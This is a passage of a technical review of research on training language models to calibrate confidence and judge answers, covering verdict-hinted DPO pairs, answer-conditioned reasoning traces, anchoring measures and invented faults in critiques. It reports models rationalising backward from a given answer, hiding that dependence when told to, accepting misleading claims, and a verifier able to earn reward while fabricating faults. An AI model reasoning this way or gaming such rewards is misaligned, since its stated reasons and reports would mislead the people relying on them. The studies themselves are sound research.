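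2. A checking system called VeriScore looks up evidence and labels each claim as supported, inconclusive or unsupported.
3. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, reads the response and the labels. It rewrites the explanations and the numbers, aiming above 0.8 for supported claims, around 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Its instructions forbid any change to the claims.
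4. The rewritten response becomes the chosen text, and the original becomes the rejected one.

The labels work like a verdict hint for each claim, so the confidence reasoning in the chosen text is induced. The claims themselves and all of the rejected text are natural.

Because the two texts in each pair make the same claims, the effect of those claims on the DPO loss largely cancels, and most of what remains concerns confidence. Independently sampled responses would usually make different claims, and a model could learn to prefer the better claims without changing its confidence. The rewriter also raises confidence in some claims and lowers it in others, so a model that became more confident in everything would do badly on the claims where the rewriter had lowered it.

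The doubt expressed in a rewrite can itself be a rationalisation. Liu and Wang's prompt includes a worked example about electric car batteries, which claims that lithium ions move from the cathode to the anode during charging and move back when the car is in use. Both claims are true, but the example labels them incorrect. In the example's rewrite, the speaker finds the two directions "easy to confuse" and lowers its confidence in the first claim from 0.99 to 0.1. This explanation sounds like honest self-examination, but it is based only on the mistaken label.

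Before the DPO stage, the model went through SFT and a round of reinforcement learning to make its claims relevant and checkable. Starting from this model, Liu and Wang compared DPO on the rewritten pairs with GRPO that rewarded only calibration. The results are for FactBench, a set of questions that tend to provoke false statements.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on FactBench | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
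|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| GRPO with a calibration reward | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| DPO on rewritten confidence | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |

GRPO moved the confidence numbers closer to the average accuracy but didn't separate true claims from false ones any better. DPO improved the separation, but the ECE barely changed and the Brier score got worse. The AUROC also rose on two other benchmarks, from 0.598 to 0.656 on LongFact and from 0.618 to 0.688 on Biography. Making the model uniformly more or less confident would not produce these gains.

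Liu and Wang say GRPO produced this result because it compares whole responses. If two responses make different claims, the one with more true claims usually gets the higher calibration reward, even if its confidence is poorly calibrated. When they rewarded accuracy and calibration together, about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9.

DPO's weak ECE and Brier score may come from its training targets. The rewriter is told whether each claim turned out to be supported, so it writes 0.9 or 0.05 even when the model could not have determined this. If claims of some kind are true 70% of the time, their confidence should be 0.7, but the chosen texts give most of them high confidence and the rest almost none. A model that imitates these texts will give confidences that are too extreme, even if it correctly judges which claims are more likely true than not.

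On Biography, the ECE fell sharply, from 0.438 to 0.195. Much of this drop came from a rise in accuracy from 49% to 65%, which is surprising because this stage does not alter any claims. Liu and Wang suggest that better calibration helps the model produce true statements. But they also drop claims with a confidence below 0.8 at test time, so the model may instead have become better at leaving out weak claims.

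### How far the result transfers

FactBench, LongFact and Biography differ from the training questions, but all three ask for long factual answers. The model might have learned which kinds of claim tend to be false, such as exact dates and lists of names, without assessing any particular claim. This would raise the AUROC on factual writing but might not help on a maths problem.

Liu and Wang repeated the full procedure on Qwen3-4B, and the AUROC on FactBench rose from 0.512 for the original model to 0.661 for the trained one. This shows that the procedure works on a second family of models, but not that a trained model's skill transfers to a new kind of task. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, because the trained model went through SFT and two rounds of reinforcement learning as well. In addition, the original model's score is based on token probabilities, while the trained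 model's is based on the numbers it stated.

On Biography, those token probabilities gave the original Llama model an AUROC of 0.691, slightly above the 0.676 that the fully trained model reached with its stated confidence. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's good scores to its low accuracy and uniformly low confidence. That could explain a low ECE but not a high AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The original model apparently already had information about which claims were doubtful, and the training at least partly taught it to put that information into words.

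Liu and Wang did not train a comparison model on natural pairs, so their gains may not depend on induced text. They could, for example, have paired sampled responses that make similar claims with different confidence, though such pairs would be rare. The Con-J and Think-J papers compare induced pairs with sampled ones on accuracy, not calibration. Xie and colleagues, like Nikazad and Ramanujan, measured confidence or error detection, but neither study describes verdict hints. None of these studies directly compares verdict-induced pairs with natural pairs on calibration.

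Training on induced pairs could produce better or worse calibration than training on other pairs. Only induced pairs can cover the errors that a model makes every time, where overconfidence is likely to be worst. Liu and Wang targeted similar cases by choosing the response with the worst Brier score from every four. But learning to reject mistakes produced on request might not lower the model's confidence in its real errors.

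### Scoring confidence against outcomes

Developers can also train confidence without preference pairs by scoring each confidence number the model states against the actual outcome. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) did this with reinforcement learning, using a model that states its confidence both before it starts to reason and after it has answered.

The two numbers have different targets. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem, so the target is the share of its sampled attempts that succeed. After answering, the target is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for each number is $1 - (p - t)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $t$ is the target. On average, this reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right, an incentive that a verdict label cannot provide.

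Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on maths problems with numerical answers. On new problems of the same kind, the smaller model's AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.806 and its ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.028. A version rewarded only for right answers became more accurate, but its AUROC ended at 0.502, so its confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The stance hypothesis describes this effect of rewarding correctness alone.

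The larger model's results again show that a low ECE doesn't mean confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A version that stated its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023, almost the same as CALIBER's 0.022, but its AUROC was 0.508, compared with 0.797 for CALIBER. It had apparently learned to state a confidence close to its average accuracy every time.

Wang and colleagues developed a method called CalibSFT, which uses SFT to prepare a model for this kind of reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each maths question and replaced the confidence number in each response with a target:

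$$c^* = 0.5\,q + 0.5\,z.$$

Here $q$ is the share of the 50 responses that were right, and $z$ is 1 if this response was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average target is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, which matches the true success rate. Because right answers get a higher target than wrong ones, the model also learns to distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones.

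Training on wrong responses would normally teach the model to imitate their mistakes. CalibSFT avoids this by applying the loss to different parts of right and wrong responses. The model learns to reproduce the reasoning, answer and confidence of a right response, but for a wrong response it learns only the confidence, with the reasoning and answer as context. The model wrote all of the reasoning without a hint, and only the confidence number is added. DPO on verdict pairs also avoids imitating wrong reasoning, but only by making the whole rejected trace less likely.

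The preparation matters because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. Wang and colleagues prove that the update to a confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. A model that says 0.95 in 99% of its responses will almost never say 0.2, so it has little chance to learn when 0.2 would be right. CalibSFT addresses this by supplying equal numbers of examples for every confidence value, and CURE's rewritten texts similarly add expressions of low confidence to the training data.

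Both groups trained only on maths and tested on other subjects, so their results are a fairer test of transfer than CURE's. GPQA contains difficult science questions, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions. The last three rows are from Wang and colleagues and show averages over eight benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. RLCR is an earlier reinforcement learning method that rewards right answers and penalises the squared error of the stated confidence.

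| Training, and test on new subjects | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CALIBER 7B, GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 |
| CALIBER 7B, TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 |
| CALIBER 7B, SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 |
| CALIBER 30B, GPQA | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| CALIBER 30B, TriviaQA | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| CALIBER 30B, SimpleQA | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |
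| CalibSFT alone | 0.469 → 0.255 | 0.657 → 0.612 |
| RLCR alone | 0.469 → 0.312 | 0.657 → 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.469 → 0.182 | 0.657 → 0.713 |

CALIBER improved the separation between right and wrong answers in five of the six tests and left it unchanged in the other. The recognition hypothesis predicts this pattern, although CALIBER uses no pairs. But a low ECE on maths did not guarantee a low ECE on other tasks. Both models remained badly overconfident on SimpleQA, where they answered only about 5% of the questions correctly.

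CalibSFT alone had a different result. On maths, it raised the AUROC from 0.719 to 0.799, so the model had learned to recognise some of its errors. On other subjects, its ECE nearly halved but its AUROC fell. The model's lower overall confidence carried over to these subjects, but its improved ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not. A test on maths alone, the training subject, would have missed this.

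Reinforcement learning does not reliably avoid this outcome. Wang and colleagues tracked RLCR and two similar methods during training. The ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but the AUROC also fell, from above 0.7 to between 0.64 and 0.68. On the final benchmarks, however, all three methods had a higher AUROC than the original model. The AUROC may look worse during training because these runs kept only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and errors on such questions are probably harder to recognise.

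### Confidence in the model's own answers

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own or the user's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question with one of the options as the answer, then asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message.

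Six open models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 did the same, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. Similar gaps appeared on school maths and on questions without multiple-choice options.

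Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four options in the model's turn, including options the model would probably not have picked. The extra confidence therefore came from the answer's position in the conversation, not from any reasoning that led to it. It appeared for both right and wrong answers, which makes it a stance in the sense used here. It was most visible for some wrong answers, where confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model.

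Moving the answer into the user's message, without any training, lowered the ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Some overconfidence remained. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidence in all four should add up to 100%, but the total was between 135% and 243% for answers from the user and between 198% and 315% for answers in the model's own turn.

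This bias affects how well the training of judges carries over to self-assessment. Con-J is trained only on answers placed in its prompt, which appear to come from someone else. Such training could make a model well calibrated about other answers but leave it too sure of its own. Xie and colleagues asked the model about its maths and trivia answers directly after it gave them, when this bias should be strongest, so some of the overconfidence they measured may come from the position of the answer. Asking the same question with the answer in the user's message would show how much.

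## Reasoning written backward from a known verdict

Researchers have compared SFT on induced traces, written with the correct answer in view, with SFT on natural traces for the same maths questions. Training on the induced traces caused a large loss of accuracy. The experiment did not use DPO on verdict pairs, so it is unclear how far the result applies to verdict hints.

### Where the mismatch comes from

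Let $Q$ be a question, $A$ its answer and $R$ a reasoning trace. A model samples its trace from $P(R \mid Q)$ when given only $Q$, and from $P(R \mid Q, A)$ when also given $A$. The difference between these two distributions is the train-inference mismatch. For a judge, $Q$ is the question together with the proposed answer, and $A$ is the verdict.

Conditioning on the answer need not cause trouble in itself. Bayes' rule gives

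$$P(R \mid Q, A) = \frac{P(R \mid Q)\,P(A \mid Q, R)}{P(A \mid Q)}.$$

The right-hand side describes the familiar procedure of sampling traces without the answer and keeping those that end in $A$. If a model that saw the answer followed this formula, its traces would look just like the successful ones it produces without seeing the answer, and training on them would be as safe as ordinary filtering.

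A model that is told the answer in advance can write a correct trace that doesn't show how to find it. Suppose a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, and the problem asks for the original price. A natural trace might try £96, find that it fails, and then divide £80 by 0.8. A model that has been asked to reach £100 can open with "The original price is £100, because 80% of £100 is £80". Both traces are correct, but only the natural one shows how to find the price. A student model that copies the other has to state a price before working it out.

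### A controlled experiment

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured the harm this does. They used Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model that already scored 95.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. (This is a different group from Lee, Zhou and colleagues, who studied pairs for solvers.)

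For each training problem, the model wrote two traces under each of two prompts. One prompt contained only the problem and produced the "natural" traces. The other also included the correct answer and an instruction to write reasoning that arrived at it, and produced the "induced" traces. Lee and colleagues discarded every trace with a wrong final answer and kept the 935 problems that had a correct trace under both prompts. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the natural traces and another on the induced traces, with identical settings and only the question as input. The table gives averages over three training runs.

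| Test | SFT on natural traces | SFT on induced traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Minerva (university science and maths) | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad-level maths) | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Training on natural traces barely changed the model's MATH-500 score, so nearly all of the 16-point gap is damage from training on induced traces. The gap was larger on harder problems. Both students scored 95.3% on the easiest MATH-500 problems, but they were about 20 points apart on the two hardest levels. AIME had only 60 problems, but the gap there was between 26 and 29 points in every run.

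Trace length does not explain the result. Induced traces were on average about 5,800 characters shorter than natural ones, so Lee and colleagues cut each natural trace to the length of its induced partner and trained a student on the shortened traces. The student scored 95.0%.

The damaged student gave no answer within the 32,768-token limit on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. On problems that both finished, it was 9.5 points less accurate. It had trained on shorter traces, yet its own were about 29% longer. Lee and colleagues think it never learned to derive an unknown answer, so it kept writing without settling on one.

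The same thing happened with code. Qwen3-8B students trained on programs that had all passed their tests solved 68.3% of MBPP+ benchmark problems if the reasoning was natural, and 58.8% if the model that wrote the reasoning had seen a reference solution first. Induced maths traces from two unrelated models, made by NVIDIA and Zhipu, lowered a Qwen3-8B student's score by 14.8 and 10.2 points respectively. A much smaller student gave erratic results, losing 16.8 points in one run, gaining 0.2 in another and losing 4.0 in a third.

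### Seeing the answer and being asked to justify it

The induced prompt both revealed the answer and told the model to reason toward it. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible and changed the instruction.

| Instruction, with the answer visible | MATH-500 after SFT |
|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9% |
| Derive it from scratch and state it only at the end | 90.7% |
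| Neutral wording, called "final-check" | 93.7% |
| Neutral wording, called "out-of-band" | 94.3% |
| (Answer not shown) | 95.1% |

With neutral wording, showing the answer lowered the student's score by only about one point. The true drop may be nearer two points, because the neutral runs used a slightly different training setup, under which a student trained on natural traces scored 96.2%. Either drop is small compared with 16 points. This agrees with the argument from Bayes' rule that the information in the answer does little harm and most of the damage comes from the request to justify it.

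Con-J's hinted prompt is the harmful kind because it states which answer is better and asks for the rationale. A developer could instead ask the model to judge from scratch and use the given verdict only as a final check, but this would work only for the true hint. A model that judged from scratch would often contradict a false hint, leaving the pair without a rejected text. If only the true-hint prompt used this instruction, the two traces would differ in a new way, and DPO could learn that difference instead of the judgement.

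### The answer-first rate

Lee and colleagues used the answer-first rate as a visible sign of backward reasoning. This is the share of traces that state the final answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. The rate was 26.6% for natural traces, 36.0% under the derive-from-scratch instruction and 47.4% for traces that reasoned toward the answer. It means little without a comparison on the same problems, because a model often finds an easy answer quickly without help.

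The students also learned to state their answers early. On MATH-500, with no answer in the prompt, the student trained on induced traces did so 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the student trained on natural traces. A gap of about 9 points remained on the 387 problems that the untrained model and both students all solved. Trace length explains part of this gap, since the first fifth of a longer trace contains more text. When "early" instead means within a fixed number of characters, the gap on those problems shrinks to between 2 and 4 points.

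Lee and colleagues then split the 935 induced traces into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that did not, and trained a student on each group. The student trained on the early group reached 64.2% accuracy, and the one trained on the late group reached 86.2%. Students trained on natural traces for the same two sets of problems reached 94.0% and 94.8%, so differences between the problems do not explain the gap. In two further runs, the gap between the early and late groups was 13 and 18 points. Filtering out early answers would therefore remove much of the harm, but not all.

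In their most informative test, they deleted the one line where the answer first appeared in each of the 438 early traces, typically about 300 characters or 1.4% of the trace. A student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8%, which closed 83% of the gap between the early group and its natural counterpart (24.6 of 29.8 points).

The rest of each trace still came from a model that already had the answer and was justifying it. If backward reasoning had left subtle flaws throughout the text, deleting one line should not have helped so much. This result makes the early answer look more like the main cause of the problem, though Lee and colleagues introduce it as a symptom of rationalisation. The student seems to learn to state an answer before working it out, and then to reason from that answer.

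### Rescued problems and other models

In STaR, the model sees the answer only for problems it has failed. Lee and colleagues imitated this by adding hinted traces for failed problems to a set of natural traces, so that 45.8% of the combined set was induced. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% after training on the natural traces alone and 91.2% after training on the combined set. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose combined set was 27.6% induced, scored 1.5 points lower than it did with natural traces alone.

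If the damage depended only on the share of induced traces, Qwen3-8B should have lost about 7 points, but it lost 4. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model also learned something new from the rescued problems, which was the reason for rescuing them. This still did not make up for the damage. GPT-J, the much weaker model in the original STaR work, had less skill to lose, so rescuing problems may have worked better for it in 2022.

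Training on induced traces harms some models much more than others. The table compares eight reasoning models, each trained on its own natural or induced traces. The second column shows the difference in answer-first rate between the two sets, which a developer can measure before training.

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate (points) | MATH-500, natural | MATH-500, induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 94.0% | 64.8% |
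| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 89.6% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 92.2% | 74.6% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 89.7% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 92.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 65.8% | 64.6% |

The rise in the rate correlates closely with the loss of accuracy (0.96), although with only eight models the margin of error is wide (0.79 to 0.99). Before testing the students, Lee and colleagues predicted losses of 24.4, 17.4, 10.1 and 7.5 points for four of the models. The observed losses were 29.8, 17.6, 12.2 and 8.8 points, so all four predictions were too low, but they put the models in the right order. A ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, had the largest rise, at 45.5 points. Lee and colleagues left it out because both of its students almost stopped giving answers, so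 the relationship is untested for the most extreme cases.

### Whether the harm extends to verdicts

The penalty disappeared on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions, the student trained on natural traces scored 37.6% and the student trained on induced traces scored 40.2%, compared with 41.9% before training. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores were 54.8%, 54.0% and 54.9%, in the same order. None of the differences between the two students was larger than chance would produce. Lee and colleagues explain that a model answers these tests by selecting an option, which takes little derivation.

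A right-or-wrong verdict is also a choice between a few options, so by this reasoning verdict hints might do no harm. I don't think developers should rely heavily on this argument, because of how the test worked.

The student models had trained on open-ended maths problems and were given multiple-choice questions only in the test. The result shows that a habit learned in one format did not carry over to another, but the experiment did not test what happens when the training traces argue for a given option.

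The untrained model's scores also look low. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 58.1% for the same model on GPQA-Diamond, 16 points higher. Lee and colleagues' multiple-choice setup may have led the model to reason less, which would make it harder to detect a habit that harms long reasoning. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on traces written with the answer visible, its score on this test fell to 49.5%. However, they didn't train a matched model on natural traces, and their training questions came from a chat service, so the choice of questions could have caused the drop.

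How much harm induced traces do probably also depends on what the model is judging. Judging a maths solution right or wrong can mean finding a faulty step, which takes the sort of derivation that these traces seem to damage, while choosing between two headlines does not. A judge that learns to answer hastily could also lose much less accuracy than a solver with the same habit, because a guess between two options is right half the time and a guess at an olympiad answer is almost never right.

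With DPO, wording that two paired traces share largely cancels in the loss, but an early verdict can't cancel, because the two traces state opposite verdicts. Training would favour the true verdict over the false one when the verdict comes early. This could improve the judge's first guess without making its verdict depend on the reasons it gives.

### Three measures of anchoring

A trace can depend on a visible answer without stating it early. Peng and colleagues call this dependence anchoring and measure it in three ways. In their experiments, $A$ is a whole chat reply, and a model writes the reasoning $R$ that supposedly led from the question $Q$ to that reply.

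Lexical anchoring is the share of the reply's distinctive words that turn up in the trace:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_w \text{idf}(w)\,\min(\text{tf}_R(w), \text{tf}_A(w))}{\sum_w \text{idf}(w)\,\text{tf}_A(w)}.$$

Here $\text{tf}_R(w)$ and $\text{tf}_A(w)$ count how often the word $w$ occurs in the trace and in the reply, and $\text{idf}(w)$ gives rare words more weight. The sums leave out common function words and words that appear in the question.

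Trajectory anchoring measures how much the reply helps to predict the trace, token by token:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_t \bigl[H(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\bigr].$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, which is high when many tokens are plausible. If two words are equally likely without the reply, the entropy is 1 bit. If the reply makes one of them 90% likely, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits, and this token adds 0.53 to the sum. Peng and colleagues sample five points along each trace to save computation.

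Probabilistic anchoring runs the other way and measures how much the trace helps to predict the reply:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(A \mid Q, R) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\ell(A \mid Q)},$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of the reply, and values outside the range from 0 to 1 move to the nearer end. If $\ell$ rises from −2 to −1.8 once the model has read the trace, the score is 0.1.

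Probabilistic anchoring would be a poor measure for verdicts, because good reasoning should make its conclusion predictable. If two verdicts are equally likely beforehand and a clear trace makes one 95% likely, the score is 0.93, whether the argument is sound or contrived. Trajectory anchoring suits verdict hints better because it measures whether the hint influenced how the trace was written.

### Why hiding the answer does not help

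As a precaution, the prompts in Double-Checker and Mirror-Critique tell the model not to reveal what it knows. Peng and colleagues tested such instructions with Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 5,000 questions per prompt. One prompt only showed the reply and asked for the reasoning. Another said three times that the reasoning must not state or hint at the reply. A harsher version threatened punishment by "the Almighty Ruler" for any leak.

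On the scale used below, natural traces score near 0 and the typical trace in this comparison scores near 50, so lower is better. The last row shows Peng and colleagues' own remedy.

| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

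Instructions to hide the answer removed a few telltale words but made the writing depend more on the answer at each step. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. To avoid an answer, a model has to keep track of it. They have not tested this explanation inside the model, but they list experiments that could, such as measuring how much the model attends to the hidden reply.

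The formula suggests a more mundane explanation that doesn't require monitoring. Once a trace states the main points of the reply, a model without the reply can read them in the trace, so the two predictions in the formula move closer together. Withholding those points keeps the predictions apart, so the score could rise even if the reply influenced the writing no more than before. Under either explanation, the student trains on text whose direction depends on something the student cannot see.

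The rise is also less certain than it looks in the table. On Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 with the milder order and to 50.4 with the threats. An earlier version of the measure showed no reliable increase after recalibration. It is safer to conclude only that hiding the answer does not reduce this kind of dependence.

Students trained by SFT on the results did not clearly benefit. With Qwen3-8B, the threatening prompt raised the score on ArenaHard, a test of difficult chat requests, from 50.8 to 52.8. But it lowered the score on MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations, from 38.2 to 33.0.

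### Skeleton-guided reasoning

As a remedy, Peng and colleagues give the model a plan to follow instead of a prohibition. Their method has two stages, and the model can see the reply in both.

1. The model writes a skeleton, usually of 6 to 12 short lines. Each line has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and describes an operation without its result: "calculate the ratio" and not "calculate 0.5".
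2. The model writes the full trace, with one paragraph for each line of the skeleton.

For a judge told that £96 is wrong, a skeleton might list two steps, applying the discount to the proposed price and comparing the result with the sale price. Neither step reveals the verdict. However, the model can still rely on the visible answer in the second stage, and Peng and colleagues' theory gives a limit only for the information that passes through the skeleton.

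Models often broke the format when given only a prompt. In a stronger version, the researchers fine-tuned a 235-billion-parameter teacher on examples of skeletons and traces, then had it write 100,000 traces for the students. The results are for Qwen3-8B after SFT.

| Source of the traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
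| Plain prompt | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Skeleton prompt | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, trained teacher | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Skeleton prompts did better than the other prompts on every test, but even the best version recovered only about 30% of the loss on AIME. Some of that loss may be unrelated to visible answers, because the training questions contained little competition maths.

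A smaller comparison on 16,000 questions did include natural traces. On ArenaHard, students of natural traces scored 45.2, or 46.7 when the teacher picked the best of three attempts. The plain visible-answer prompt gave 44.0, the skeleton prompt 48.2 and the trained skeleton teacher 55.1. So on open-ended chat, showing the answer lowered scores only slightly, and with skeletons it raised them. This comparison is less clean than Lee and colleagues' experiment because the visible-answer students also learned from replies that a strong model had polished over several rounds. Peng and colleagues also write the training loss for the strongest version with the reply in the student's input, so it is unclear how that student learns to manage without one.

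For problems with a checkable answer, Lee and colleagues' results favour the simpler policy of not showing the answer. This isn't always possible for verdict pairs, because a judge that always gives the same verdict produces a natural trace for only one side of the pair.

### Invented faults

A hint that an answer is wrong also forces the model to name an error whether or not it can find one. Suppose a model can find the real mistake in 60 of 100 wrong solutions. Without a hint, it might reject another 10 for errors that aren't there and accept the other 30. A filter that keeps only critiques with the correct verdict drops those 30, which leaves 60 sound critiques out of 70, or 86%. With a hint, the model rejects all 100 and the filter drops nothing, so only 60% of the critiques are sound unless the hint prompts a more careful search.

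*RealCritic* (2025), a benchmark for critiques, includes this failure among its types of bad critique. The critic correctly judges a solution wrong but misses the true error. In another type, the critic confirms every step of a correct solution but still calls it wrong, as a model given a false hint might do.

In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo check solutions to maths problems step by step. They kept a critique of a wrong solution only if it marked some step as wrong and a corrected solution starting from that step reached the right answer. They then examined 100 of the surviving critiques from each of two datasets, GSM8K and MATH, by hand, and counted a critique as valid if it identified both the first wrong step and why it was wrong. They judged 86% valid on GSM8K and 85% on MATH.

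The same check shows how a filter can miss bad critiques. On GSM8K, 97 of the 100 corrected solutions were flawless, but only 86 of the critiques behind them were valid, so at least 11 flawless corrections followed a faulty critique. The minimum for MATH is also 11. Double-Checker relies on a similar filter. Zheng and colleagues do not describe telling the critic whether a solution was right, so their 15% does not measure the effect of hints.

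In *Med-CoDE* (2025), reviewers accepted about 240 of 265 critiques (91%) in which a model compared a medical answer with the reference answer. That is higher than the 77% to 80% that Yang and colleagues reported for their critic, which also saw a reference solution. Neither figure covers the harder case that a verdict hint creates, in which the critic knows only that the answer is wrong.

Judges that receive no hint also give flawed reasons for correct verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared judges' critiques with those of human annotators on general preference data. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's. Flawed critiques included those that made true but trivial complaints and missed the main fault. Correct answers with flawed reasoning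 were very rare when models solved maths problems, which are much harder to get right by guessing.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke human explanations into separate points and counted how many a judge model recovered. The best of 19 models recovered about 40%. In one example, the models judged sets of advertisements that were supposed to be at most 100 characters each. OpenAI's o3-mini preferred the right set, but partly because the set's heading included the words "Under 100 Characters", and it never checked the lengths. Its reasons matched none of the four human points. The larger o3 reached the same verdict and matched three.

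Models also find fault with correct work without being told to. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models often judged that correct code failed its requirements. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes one way this happens with programming problems, in which the critic traces the code incorrectly and bases its objection on the result. A false hint would presumably make such errors more common, since models tend to accept what a prompt asserts. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) found that models adopted misleading claims about code in over 90% of cases in some conditions. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an experiment by Shahriar and colleagues in which labels such as "marked SAFE" mainly changed how willing models were to flag code, not how well they distinguished safe code from vulnerable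 code.

The effect of invented faults on a trained judge depends on the training method. With 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and assuming that Zheng and colleagues' rate of about 15% applies, SFT on traces with true hints would include about 15 invented faults as examples to imitate and nothing to discourage them. DPO would include the same 15 among its chosen texts, but its rejected texts would contain up to 100 more, because any complaint that justifies rejecting a right answer has to be invented. On balance, DPO should discourage invented faults. The 15 it rewards are still a problem, because they come from the wrong answers whose errors the model could not find.

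Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict reduces the problem, at least in reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and give it a score. The verifier could earn full reward for the right score while making up the faults. So they had mathematicians rate its analyses, trained a second model to predict those ratings, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's rating. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no change in how accurately the verifier scored proofs. Because the same model helped set the reward, some of the gain may come from analyses that satisfy it without being better. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared their judge's reasons with human ones. Training on verdicts alone had lowered the agreement between them, and adding a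 reward for matching the human reasons raised it from 25% to 37%.

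## Loss of expressed doubt

A model working on a hard problem often writes words such as "wait" or "perhaps", then rechecks a step or tries another approach. A model that can see the solution has less reason to hesitate. Two studies from Microsoft Research examined the effect of training a model on traces with the hesitation removed. They used SFT and reinforcement learning on maths problems, so their results do not directly cover DPO on verdict pairs.

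### How a visible solution removes hesitation

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, chose 100 maths problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in at most half of its attempts. They gave the model each problem with four different prompts and counted ten doubt words in its responses, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". The first prompt contained only the problem. The second added a full correct solution with all its reasoning, and the third added only the short write-up from the end of that solution. The fourth added a new solution that the model had written after seeing the full one.

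| Added to the problem | Correct answers | Tokens per trace | Doubt words per trace | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Write-up only | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Rewritten solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
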